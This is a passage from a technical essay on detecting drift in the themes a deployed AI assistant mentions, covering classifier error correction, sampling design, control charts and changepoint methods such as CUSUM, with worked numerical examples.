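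Huang and colleagues used a related statistic to find which values went with which tasks. For each pair, they subtracted the count expected if values and tasks were unrelated from the observed count, then divided the difference by its standard error. A theme that belongs to one subject scores very high for that subject. If ten mentions all fall in one of 53 equal subject categories, the score for that category is about 23. If steering adds 90 mentions spread evenly over all the categories, the score drops to about 7, even though the category has gained mentions. A score that falls while total mentions rise is therefore another sign that the theme has spread across subjects.

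### What classifier errors do to the count

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Its recall is the share of real mentions that it recognizes, and its false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between them:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

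Suppose the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a normal hour, it finds 9 of the 10 real mentions and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,990 responses, so the operator sees a count of about 109. If the real mentions rise tenfold to 100, the classifier finds 90 of them and still wrongly flags about 100 other responses, so the count rises by only about 75%, to about 190.

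The operator can still detect that rise, because chance moves a count of 109 by about 10 either way and 190 is far outside that range. Classifier errors obscure small shifts much more. A rise from 10 real mentions to 15 moves the observed count from 109 to between 113 and 114, which is too small a change to detect in a single hour. The operator would need about 13 times as many responses to detect it as clearly as with a perfect classifier.

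Real classifiers can be much worse than this. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones on about 50 conversations per country. For the category "Expressing", which covers conversations in which people mainly express themselves, recall was 78%, but precision, the share of flagged conversations that belonged to the category, was only 35%. In the running example, precision is about 8% in a normal hour because real mentions are rare.

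If the operator knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a collection of examples with human labels. A rare theme requires many labels because a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the count. If the rate is estimated at 0.10% but is really 0.11%, the classifier flags 10 more responses an hour than expected, and the corrected estimate is 21 mentions instead of 10. Even a rough estimate of the rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 human labels.

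*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that an operator can reuse one calibration for several models only if the classifier makes the same errors on all of them. A goblin classifier might produce more false positives on a new model with a more playful style, even if that model never mentions goblins. A constant false-positive rate does little harm to change detection beyond adding noise, but a shift in that rate can look exactly like drift.

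Checking the flagged responses a second time is often the cheapest way to remove false positives. Only about 109 responses are flagged an hour, so the operator can send them all to a stronger, more expensive model. If that model confirms 95% of the real mentions and rejects 99% of the false ones, the count is about 10 in a normal hour and 87 after the tenfold rise.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

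People can also check the flagged responses, but this reveals only false positives, not the cases the classifier missed. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) looked for online survey tasks that explicitly forbade the use of AI, but a random sample of 100 tasks contained too few such bans to test the classifier. The researchers therefore read all 73 submissions that it had flagged and confirmed 61, a precision of 83.6%. They could not estimate recall because nobody had looked for bans among the unflagged submissions. One way to measure recall for a rare theme is to build a test set in which it is common. Sheahan did this for misbehaviour in general, mixing real traffic with examples that human testers had provoked.

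A different approach leaves the classifier's error rates alone and corrects the total. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model's error rate over time. At each step, the monitor receives one example with a human label and 15 with only machine labels. It averages the machine labels, then adds a correction, the human label minus the machine label on the example that has both. A weight, which the monitor adjusts using past data, controls how much the machine labels count. The estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are, and accurate machine labels make it less noisy.

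The monitor then computes a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises the alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal error rate plus a tolerance the operator chose. The bounds remain valid however often the operator checks them. In most of the experiments, the team capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 25%.

In one test, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 the team gave it questions it could not answer. Its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with human and machine labels together, compared with about step 530 with human labels alone. Better machine labels brought the alarm earlier, from step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model to step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In a test on images, a method that used only machine labels never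 raised the alarm.

The method improved modestly on human labels alone, but as it stands it would be slow to detect sudden drift, mainly because it tracks an average since the beginning. Suppose a theme has appeared in 10 responses an hour for 30 days and then jumps to 100. The average would take another 90 hours to reach 20. To detect the jump sooner, an operator would have to restart the average regularly or use a statistic that gives more weight to recent hours.

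Labeling responses at random works poorly for rare themes. If people label 1,000 random responses from the hourly sample, they will usually find no real mentions and only about one response that the classifier flagged. The correction then has a typical error of about 100 mentions per 100,000, ten times the rate the operator is trying to measure. Labels are far more useful when people choose responses that might contain the theme.

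*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily system of this kind for content that breaks a platform's rules. A model scores the content, and the system samples likely violations and widely seen items more heavily. To keep the estimate unbiased, the system weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A response 20 times as likely as others to be sampled counts one twentieth as much. Every response, even one that looks harmless, needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will omit whatever the scoring model fails to flag.

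### How many responses to sample, and from where

A sample has a 95% chance of containing an event at least once if its size is about three divided by the event's rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the equivalent rate for 100,000 responses as about 0.003%. The theme in the running example appears once in 10,000 responses, so a sample of 30,000 is enough. One example is weak evidence, so Williams and colleagues wanted at least ten of any new misbehaviour. They calculated that about 700,000 responses would almost certainly contain that many if the rate was 0.003% or higher.

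Detecting a large jump takes fewer responses than measuring a rate. With 10,000 responses an hour, the theme normally appears once an hour, and a tenfold jump raises that to 10 mentions. An alarm set at seven mentions would give a false alarm about once every 16 months and catch the jump in a little over an hour on average. With 1,000 responses an hour, the operator would have to set the alarm at three mentions to limit false alarms to one every nine months, and catching the jump would take 12 hours on average. These figures assume a perfect classifier. The full 100,000 responses are useful mainly for detecting smaller shifts, working with imperfect classifiers and analyzing breadth.

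The operator also has to decide whether to sample responses or whole conversations. Tamkin and colleagues used both methods. Sampling responses and keeping the latest one from each conversation favours long conversations, while sampling whole conversations gives long and short ones equal weight. Either method works if the operator never switches, since switching would change the counts. Heavy users can also dominate a sample. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, and about 639,000 remained after it filtered them for unique users.

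A sample can only reveal drift in the traffic it covers. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Drift caused by a faulty prompt in a business product would therefore not have appeared in their counts.

Small segments need a larger share of the sample than of the traffic. Suppose a personality has 2.5% of the traffic. If the operator samples it four times as heavily as the rest, the sample includes 10,000 of its responses an hour instead of 2,500, enough to catch a tenfold jump in about an hour. A service as large as ChatGPT has enough responses for this, since 2.5% of its 2025 volume is about 3 million an hour. When calculating the overall rate, the operator gives each of the personality's responses a quarter of the weight of other responses.

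The number of segments grows quickly when an operator combines model version, language and personality. Ten versions, twenty languages and five personalities make 1,000 combinations. At 10,000 responses each, an hourly Clio run on all of them would have cost about $4,900 in 2024 prices. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same obstacle at Pinterest, where labelling every segment of every experiment with a language model was too slow and expensive to be the default. Covering the 35 versions, languages and personalities separately takes at most 350,000 responses, or about $170 an hour, and usually fewer because each response counts towards its version, its language and its personality. But these broader segments dilute a fault that affects only one combination, such as one personality in Portuguese. Word counts are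 cheap enough to keep for all 1,000 combinations, so the operator can use them to decide where to run the classifiers.

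## Control charts for the rate of a theme

An operator with an hourly count for a theme has to decide which counts are high enough to investigate. Manufacturers had to make the same decision about counts of defective parts. According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025), Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart at AT&T in 1924 to separate the ordinary variation of a process from variation that has a specific cause.

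### The Shewhart chart

A Shewhart chart plots one number per period, with limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the limits for a chart of such counts, the c-chart, which in terms of the mean count μ are:

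limits = μ ± 3√μ

For a theme with a mean of 10 mentions an hour, the limits are 0.5 and 19.5. An hour with no mentions, or with 20 or more, triggers an alarm.

The c-chart assumes that every hour's sample has the same size. If the size n varies, the operator can plot the proportion of responses that contain the theme on a p-chart, where p̄ is the average proportion:

limits = p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

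With 100,000 responses, the upper limit is again 19.5 per 100,000. If a logging fault leaves only 25,000 responses in one hour, the limit for that hour rises to 29 per 100,000, because a smaller sample gives a noisier rate.

The operator uses a chart in two phases. In phase one, it collects a baseline, removes any hours with known incidents and calculates the limits. In phase two, it compares each new hour with those limits. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the standard guideline for phase one, which is four or five days of hourly counts. That is barely enough here. A baseline of 100 hours has about a one in seven chance of underestimating the mean enough to lower the trigger from 20 to 19, which would roughly double the rate of false alarms. Any steering already under way during phase one also becomes part of the baseline, so the chart can miss it.

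A limit's false-alarm rate depends on α, the chance that a normal hour crosses it. If that chance is the same every hour, whatever happened before, the average run length is 1/α, as Nguyen and Wang (2026) show in *Statistical process control via p-values*. A Poisson count with a mean of 10 reaches 20 with probability 0.00345, so a false alarm comes about every 290 hours. A normal distribution would cross its upper three-sigma limit only about every 740 hours, because its upper tail is shorter. The operator cannot fine-tune the average run length, because counts are whole numbers. Moving the trigger from 20 to 21 raises it from 290 hours to 630. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) reports the same difficulty for a process with a mean of 1.48, where no c-chart came close to the intended average run length of 370.

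With a trigger of 24, a false alarm occurs about every 8,300 hours, or nearly a year, but the average delay in detecting a shift to 15 grows from about 8 hours to 51.

The Shewhart chart is slow to detect small shifts because it tests each hour separately. Three hours with 18 mentions each raise no alarm, although together they are much stronger evidence of a shift than a single hour with 20. The Western Electric rules of 1958, which Chang and Ghafariasl list, partly address this by also raising an alarm for patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the mean. In the example, eight hours in a row above 10 would happen by chance about once every 1,900 hours, and this rule alone would catch the shift to 15 in about 15 hours. However, each additional rule adds false alarms.

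### Exponentially weighted moving averages

A more systematic way to combine hours is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959. Each hour, the operator mixes the new count Yₜ with the previous value of the average:

Zₜ = λYₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the latest hour contributes 20% of the average, the hour before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. A weight of 1 gives the Shewhart chart again. Once the chart has run for a while, its limits are:

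limits = μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the hourly count, and L is a multiplier, like the 3 in a three-sigma limit. With λ at 0.2, the square root equals one third, so the average varies a third as much as the hourly counts. A lasting shift in the mean eventually moves the average by the full size of the shift, so it is easier to distinguish from noise in the average than in the hourly counts.

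*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) calculates how long such charts take to detect shifts of different sizes in normally distributed data. The table gives the average number of observations until the alarm, for charts with an average run length of about 500 when there is no shift.

| Size of shift | Shewhart (λ = 1) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.05 |
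|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 201 | 47.7 | 30.6 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Smaller weights work better for smaller shifts. For this average run length, the best weight is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation and around 0.37 for two. Smoothing also reduces the extra detection delay that comes with making false alarms rarer. With the best weight for a one-standard-deviation shift, increasing the average run length from 500 to 5,000 observations lengthens the delay only from about 10 observations to 15. The same change on a Shewhart chart would lengthen it from 55 to about 300.

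In the running example, the shift from 10 to 15 is about 1.6 standard deviations. An EWMA with a weight of 0.2 and an upper limit of about 14 has roughly the same false alarm rate as a Shewhart chart with a trigger of 24, but it detects this shift in roughly 8 hours instead of 51. It also detects the shift to 100 in the first hour, since 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 is 28, twice the limit.

If a theme has been unusually rare for a few hours when steering begins, the EWMA starts low and takes longer to reach its upper limit. In one chart that Lucas and Saccucci examined, the worst starting position lengthened the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from about 10 observations to 13. They recommend adding Shewhart limits to the same chart, so that a single extreme observation raises the alarm whatever the value of the average. These limits should be 4 to 4.5 standard deviations from the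 mean, so that they add few false alarms. For a mean of 10, the trigger would be between 23 and 25.

Another of their refinements is to restart the chart with the average already halfway to its limit. This is useful after a release or a repair, when something is more likely than usual to be wrong. With a weight of 0.1, the head start cut the detection delay from 10.3 observations to 6.9 for a one-standard-deviation shift present from the beginning. The average run length with no shift fell only from 500 to 468.

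### Why textbook limits fail on large counts

All these limits assume that the theme's underlying rate is constant when nothing is wrong. In fact, the rate varies. Chance variation largely hides this at small counts, but the assumption fails badly at large ones.

Suppose a more common theme has a mean of 1,000 mentions an hour. The Poisson standard deviation is 32, so the upper three-sigma limit is 1,095. But the true rate may also vary from hour to hour as the users and their interests change. If this variation has a standard deviation of 20%, or 200 mentions, the total standard deviation is √(1,000 + 200²), or about 202, because variances add. The upper limit is then less than half a standard deviation above the mean, and roughly a third of normal hours exceed it.

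The same thing happens with other large counts. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives 20 weeks of figures from emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, which had about 280,000 attendances a week. On average, staff saw 95.3% of patients within four hours. The p-chart's limits are only about 0.12 percentage points either side of that average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. A chart with limits based on the variation from week to week shows no sign of anything unusual.

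A larger sample does not remove the variation in the rate itself. If the rate varies by 20%, the standard deviation of the count is 37% of the mean when the mean is 10 and 20.2% when it is 1,000. It would still be 20% if the operator counted every response in the traffic. Lucas and Saccucci report the same limit in chemical processes, where taking more samples at one time reduces only the short-term variation. For a theme this common, the operator gains more from explaining why the rate varies than from reading more responses.

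### Modelling the day and the week

Much of the variation depends on the time of day, the day of the week and the time of year. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. On desktop computers, work and careers overtook technology as the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy rose in the ranking late at night. Programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends. Conversations about relationships surged around Valentine's Day. The paper gives topic rankings but not hourly rates, so it doesn't show how much these cycles would change a count. The topics mostly reflect what users ask about, so the unsolicited-mention rate probably has weaker cycles than the total.

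A constant limit works poorly in both halves of such a cycle. Suppose a theme averages 5 mentions an hour at night and 15 during the day. A trigger of 20 gives a false alarm about every 8 daytime hours and takes about 8 hours to detect a tripling of the night-time rate. Separate limits would put the trigger at 12 at night and 27 during the day. The same tripling would then raise an alarm in little more than an hour. Fast detection at night matters because both of Grok's 2025 incidents began at night in California.

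To set such limits, the operator estimates the expected count for each hour. It could use a separate average for each of the 168 hours in a week, but eight weeks of data would give only about 80 mentions for each, with a typical error of 11%. Multiplying a factor for the hour of the day by one for the day of the week requires only 31 factors. Each hour-of-day factor is then based on about 560 mentions, which reduces its error to about 4%. Because hourly patterns differ between working days and weekends, a separate hourly profile for each is a reasonable compromise. For annual events such as Valentine's Day and tax deadlines, the operator needs either last year's data or a calendar kept by hand.

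The operator then charts the difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the standard deviation for that hour. Chang and Ghafariasl describe this approach of charting forecast errors for data in which neighbouring observations resemble each other. They also mention the simpler remedy of keeping only some of the observations, but keeping every tenth one, for example, makes the chart ten times slower to react.

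Good forecasts allow much tighter limits. In the example with a mean of 1,000, a three-sigma limit that allows for 20% variation in the rate is 1,607. If modelling the cycles reduces the unexplained variation to 5%, the limit falls to 1,177. A 20% increase in the theme would then raise an alarm in under two hours on average, instead of roughly 20.

### Limits based on observed variation

Some variation remains after the operator has modelled the cycles, and the limits have to allow for it. The simplest way is to replace the Poisson standard deviation with the one observed in the baseline. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) notes that this accounts for excess variation but relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small counts.

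David Laney's correction, which *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* recommends, keeps the p-chart formula and multiplies the width of its limits by a factor calculated from the data. To estimate the factor, the operator expresses each hour's rate as a number of textbook standard deviations from the mean, averages the absolute differences between successive hours, and divides by 1.128. For independent Poisson counts, the factor is close to 1. For the emergency departments, it is between 10 and 11, and all 20 weeks fall inside the widened limits. Using such a correction by default does little harm. *The I′-chart* compares a closely related method with the ordinary p-chart on deaths from bloodstream infections, where the counts are low, and finds a negligible difference.

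Laney's factor is calculated only from the differences between neighbouring hours, so it is a poor substitute for modelling the cycles. If the 20% variation around 1,000 mentions were a smooth daily wave, successive hours would differ little and the corrected limit would be about 1,150. The daily peak would be near 1,280, so the chart would raise alarms for about eight hours every day.

The negative binomial distribution is a better fit for rare themes. It treats each hour's underlying rate as random, so its variance is larger than its mean. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* discusses particle counts with a variance 3.5 times the mean, for which an earlier analyst had preferred this distribution. Even much smaller excess variance makes false alarms more frequent. When the mean is 10, 20% variation in the rate raises the variance to 1.4 times the mean. This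 shortens the average run length from 290 hours to about 80 for a trigger of 20, and from 8,300 hours to about 720 for a trigger of 24. An operator can check its own data for excess variation by dividing the variance of the baseline counts by their mean.

An empirical limit assumes no distribution. The operator ranks the baseline hours and sets the limit at a high percentile. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, point out that a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 requires far more than 1,000 baseline observations. A thousand hours is already six weeks, and a rate of one in 8,300 would need several years of stable data, which an assistant that changes every few months cannot provide.

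Bootstrapping makes better use of a short record. The operator builds many artificial histories by sampling the baseline with replacement, runs the chart on each, and chooses the limit that gives the desired false-alarm rate. Wu and Apley use two nested loops. The outer loop resamples the baseline to account for errors in what the operator estimated from it, and the inner loop simulates future data. They found that the standard version of this procedure substantially underestimates how much the chart's statistic varies, and derived a correction.

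Their method monitors prediction models, so an operator would have to adapt it to theme counts. The adapted method should resample whole days instead of single hours, so that neighbouring hours still resemble each other. Bootstrapping suits an EWMA better than a Shewhart chart, which judges each hour separately. Resampling can combine ordinary hours into unusual sequences, but it cannot produce a single hour more extreme than any in the baseline.

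### Fixed and moving baselines

The operator also has to decide whether to keep updating the baseline. For language models, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing current behaviour either with the previous period or with a stored original.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares a fixed and a moving baseline in a simulation. Five GPT-4o-mini agents answered 50 questions from their own databases of remembered answers. Forty of the correct answers never changed, and each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at every step. When one changed, only the agent that had started with that question received the new answer automatically. At each step, each agent chose another, asked it five questions and stored what it learned. The researchers turned the agents' answers into embeddings,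 reduced these to one number per step for the whole group, and plotted that number on a control chart.

The researchers first calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the plotted number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were behaving as they should. The researchers then recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps. These moving limits followed the drift, so the number stayed mostly inside them.

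The simulation differs greatly from a chart of theme counts. It had five agents instead of millions of users, and the researchers calculated the plotted numbers from the whole run, so each number depended partly on later data. But the fixed limits failed because they described a process that had since changed for legitimate reasons, and that problem can affect any chart. Xie cites the study in warning that fixed baselines may be inadequate for systems that learn or drift.

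A short moving window gives a noisy estimate of what is normal, which makes false alarms more frequent. According to a formula in the study, three-sigma limits for normally distributed data give a false alarm about every 320 observations with a window of 200, but about every 136 with a window of 24. A lasting jump also becomes part of the baseline once it fills the window, so the alarm can stop while the problem continues. Moving limits also shift with slow changes, so the chart can miss them.

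The practical solution is to run two charts side by side. A short-memory chart compares each hour's count with a forecast from the last few weeks and uses a high trigger. It is meant to catch large jumps, like Grok's, within the first hour, and its alarms should reach someone immediately, even at night. A long-memory chart, an EWMA with a small weight, compares the theme's rate with a frozen reference, which is a fixed record of normal traffic from before the latest release. It detects smaller changes that last for days, but it also raises more alarms caused by shifts in users' interests over the year. In the Copilot data, for example, programming was much more common in January than in September. Someone can review this chart's alarms during working hours.

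The operator should keep a frozen reference from before every release, because a theme can grow in steps. If its rate rises 30% with each of three successive models, no single step looks dramatic, but the rate has more than doubled since the first reference. Each reference should include the hourly and weekly factors, so that the operator does not compare a Sunday night directly with a Monday morning.

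Frozen references matter most just after a release. Xie notes that after a confirmed change, an operator may need to suspend its old statistical guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions. But a baseline rebuilt after a faulty release will include the fault. If OpenAI had been charting the word "goblin" and had relearned its limits in the weeks after GPT-5.1, the higher rate would have fallen within the new limits. A reference from before the release would still have shown the rise.

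## Changepoint detection and the shortest possible delay

An EWMA combines evidence from several hours, but someone has to choose its weight. The theory of changepoint detection shows which rule has the best trade-off between false alarms and delay. It also gives a lower limit on the delay, so an operator can tell whether a slow monitor needs a better method or more data.

### The problem and the CUSUM rule

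Suppose the hourly counts x₁, x₂, x₃, … follow one distribution, f₀, until an unknown time and another, f₁, from then on. After each count, the operator uses only the counts so far to decide whether to raise the alarm or wait. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, define the task as minimizing the average detection delay for the worst-case changepoint while keeping the average run length at or above a chosen value. Without that constraint the task would be trivial, because an alarm that always rings has no delay.

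The log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), measures how strongly a single count points to a change. It is positive if the count is likelier after the change than before it. For Poisson counts with a mean of λ₀ before the change and λ₁ after it, the ratio simplifies to:

z = x log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

Logarithms here are natural. For a shift from 10 mentions an hour to 15, z is 0.4055x − 5, so 13 or more mentions in an hour are evidence for the shift and 12 or fewer are evidence against it.

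If the operator knew when the change would have begun, it could add up z from that hour onwards. Since it does not know, it has to consider every possible starting hour and take the largest sum. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with one running number that starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ)

The rule needs to track only one number because each new count adds the same amount to the sum from every earlier starting hour, so the best starting hour remains the best unless its sum falls below zero. If it does, starting afresh is better, and the rule resets the number to zero.

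Here is the calculation for six invented hours, with an alarm limit of 7.3.

| Hour | Mentions | 0.4055 × mentions − 5 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.68 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 19 | 2.70 | 5.27 |
| 6 | 18 | 2.30 | 7.57 |

The alarm comes in the sixth hour, although every hour had fewer than 20 mentions. A Shewhart chart with a trigger of 24, which has about the same false-alarm rate, would not have raised an alarm.

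The limit is chosen based on how the CUSUM behaves when nothing has changed. Its average step is then negative, so it keeps falling back to zero and starting again. Wang and Xie show that the chance of any one start reaching a limit b before falling back is at most e⁻ᵇ. A false alarm therefore takes at least eᵇ starts on average, and each start lasts at least an hour, so a limit of 9.02 guarantees an average run length of at least 8,300 hours. This guarantee is cautious, since a more accurate approximation puts the average run length for that limit at about 45,000 hours. The same approximation gives about 8,300 hours for the limit of 7.3 in the table.

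### How short the delay can be

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation once the change has happened. In words, it is the amount of evidence for the change that a typical new observation supplies. For Poisson counts it is:

D = λ₁ log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

For a shift from 10 to 15, D is about 1.08 per hour. Each hour after the change therefore typically multiplies the odds in favour of a change by e¹·⁰⁸, or about three. An operator who accepts one false alarm every 8,300 hours needs these factors to multiply to roughly 8,300, which takes a little over eight hours. The general rule is:

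shortest average delay ≈ log(average run length) ÷ D

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do better than this when the average run length is very long, and that CUSUM achieves it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, which assumes the worst changepoint and the worst history before it. Both results hold only if the operator knows the distributions before and after the change.

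The table applies the rule to shifts of different sizes and compares it with the equally strict Shewhart chart.

| New rate (normally 10 an hour) | D per hour | Shortest delay by the rule | Shewhart chart, trigger 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.19 | 48 hours | 680 hours |
| 15 | 1.08 | 8 hours | 51 hours |
| 20 | 3.9 | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 30 | 13 | 42 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 100 | 140 | 4 minutes | 1 hour |

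The rule is only approximate at realistic run lengths. The CUSUM with a limit of 7.3 takes about seven and a half hours to detect the shift to 15, slightly less than the rule gives. The well-chosen EWMA takes about eight, so an operator who already has one gains little by replacing it. The Shewhart chart is much slower for small shifts, but it gives the best chance of detecting a change in the hour it occurs, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out.

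Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, reducing false alarms adds little delay. Making them ten times rarer adds about two hours for the shift to 15 and one minute for the shift to 100.

More evidence per hour shortens the delay proportionally, so doubling the sample to 200,000 responses an hour would halve the eight hours to four. Counting the affected traffic separately can help even more. For the tenfold rise confined to a personality with 2.5% of the traffic, the shortest delay falls from about 38 hours in the whole sample to about two and a half hours in a separate count for that personality, without sampling more responses.

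For the tenfold jump across all traffic, four minutes is slightly too low. A monitor that updates every minute has 60 times as many chances of a false alarm as an hourly one, so it needs more evidence to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the rule then gives between five and six minutes. That is still short compared with the rest of the process. If the software judges responses in hourly batches, the average mention waits half an hour before anyone can count it. Then someone has to read the alarm, believe it and find the cause. In July 2025, xAI took 16 hours to disable Grok after the faulty update. For large shifts, a better statistic would therefore save almost no time. An operator would gain more from five-minute batches and having someone awake at all hours to respond to alarms.

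### What an imperfect classifier costs

By the same rule, classifier errors lengthen the shortest possible delay. The earlier classifier finds 90% of real mentions and wrongly flags 0.1% of other responses. With these errors, the divergence for a shift from 10 to 15 real mentions an hour falls from 1.08 to about 0.09 per hour, and the shortest delay grows from eight hours to about four days. For the tenfold jump, the delay grows from four minutes to 22.

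*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured a similar loss inside single responses, where the task was to detect the token at which a model starts making things up. The rule gave a shortest possible delay of 1.3 tokens if the operator tolerates a false alarm every 100 tokens, but the best detectors took 11 to 13. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score that the detector accumulated, which captured about 22% of the evidence in the data. A CUSUM built on a badly fitting distribution took 41 tokens.

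Even the delay of 11 to 13 tokens counts only the cases the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. An operator who tests a monitor on simulated steering should likewise include runs with no alarm when measuring delay.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

An operator has to tune a CUSUM to a specific new rate, but rarely knows that rate in advance. If the operator tunes the chart to 15 mentions an hour and the rate rises only to 12, the average step is still slightly negative (0.4055 × 12 − 5 = −0.13). The chart keeps falling back to zero and takes about 60 hours on average to raise the alarm. In an hour with 100 mentions, the same chart gains more than 35 points, almost five times its limit. Overestimating the shift therefore delays the alarm more than underestimating it does, so a sensible operator tunes a single CUSUM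 to the smallest shift worth investigating.

The operator can also run several CUSUMs in parallel, such as ones tuned to 12, 15, 20, 30 and 100 mentions an hour. Five charts can give up to five times as many false alarms as one, so the operator raises each limit by log 5, or about 1.6. That adds about an hour and a half to the delay in detecting the shift to 15. Another chart can detect falls. By the same rule, a drop from 10 mentions an hour to 5 takes about six hours to detect.

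The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) method considers every possible new rate. For each possible starting hour, it compares the number of mentions since then, a, with the number expected, b, and calculates:

a log(a/b) − (a − b)

It then takes the largest result among the starting hours with more mentions than expected. In the six-hour example, the largest result comes from starting at the third hour. The last four hours contain 68 mentions where 40 are normal, so the estimated new rate is 17 an hour and the result is 8.1. The CUSUM reached only 7.6 because it assumed a new rate of 15 an hour. But the GLR method searches through more possibilities, so it needs a higher limit to keep false alarms equally rare.

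Its other drawback is that a straightforward version must reconsider every past hour each time. One remedy is to consider only starting hours within a recent window. Wang and Xie give the minimum window as log(average run length) ÷ D for the smallest shift of interest, which is about two days for a shift to 12.

*Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the full search by discarding each starting time as soon as no future data could make it the best. After a year of hourly counts, only about five starting times remain on average. The algorithm was designed for small satellites that count photons to look for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant exploding stars. In eight days of data from the Fermi space telescope, it found all six bursts that Fermi's own system had detected. It also found an event that Fermi's system had missed but that was listed in a catalogue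 of candidates. The algorithm accepts a varying background, so an operator can use the expected count for each hour of the day and week instead of a constant 10.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, like CUSUM, assumes known rates before and after the change. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting hours, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)

In the example, R reaches about 4,500 in the sixth hour. According to Wang and Xie, the procedure is exactly optimal by a measure that averages the delay over possible changepoints instead of taking the worst delay. This measure may suit an operator better. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) treats the case in which a change comes only in the distant future, after repeated false alarms, as a separate problem. Monitors normally face this case. In practice, the two procedures perform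 similarly.

Bayesian methods produce a probability instead of a score. Albert Shiryaev's original rule assumes a constant chance of a change in each hour. If that chance is one in 1,000, or about one change every six weeks, the six counts in the example raise the probability that a change has occurred to about 82%. An on-call engineer can interpret that more easily than a CUSUM of 7.57. But the probability depends on how often changes are assumed to happen. If the assumed rate is one change every 10,000 hours, the same counts give only about 31%.

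Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, dropped the assumption of known rates. Their method tracks the run length, r, which here means the number of hours since the last change and has nothing to do with the average run length. For each possible r, it keeps a probability and an estimate of the current rate from the last r hours. When a new count x arrives, it updates the probabilities in two steps, where H is the chance of a change in any hour and p(x | r) is how likely the count was, given the last r hours:

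- The run continues: new weight of r + 1 = old probability of r × p(x | r) × (1 − H)
- A change occurs: new weight of 0 = the sum over all r of old probability of r × p(x | r) × H

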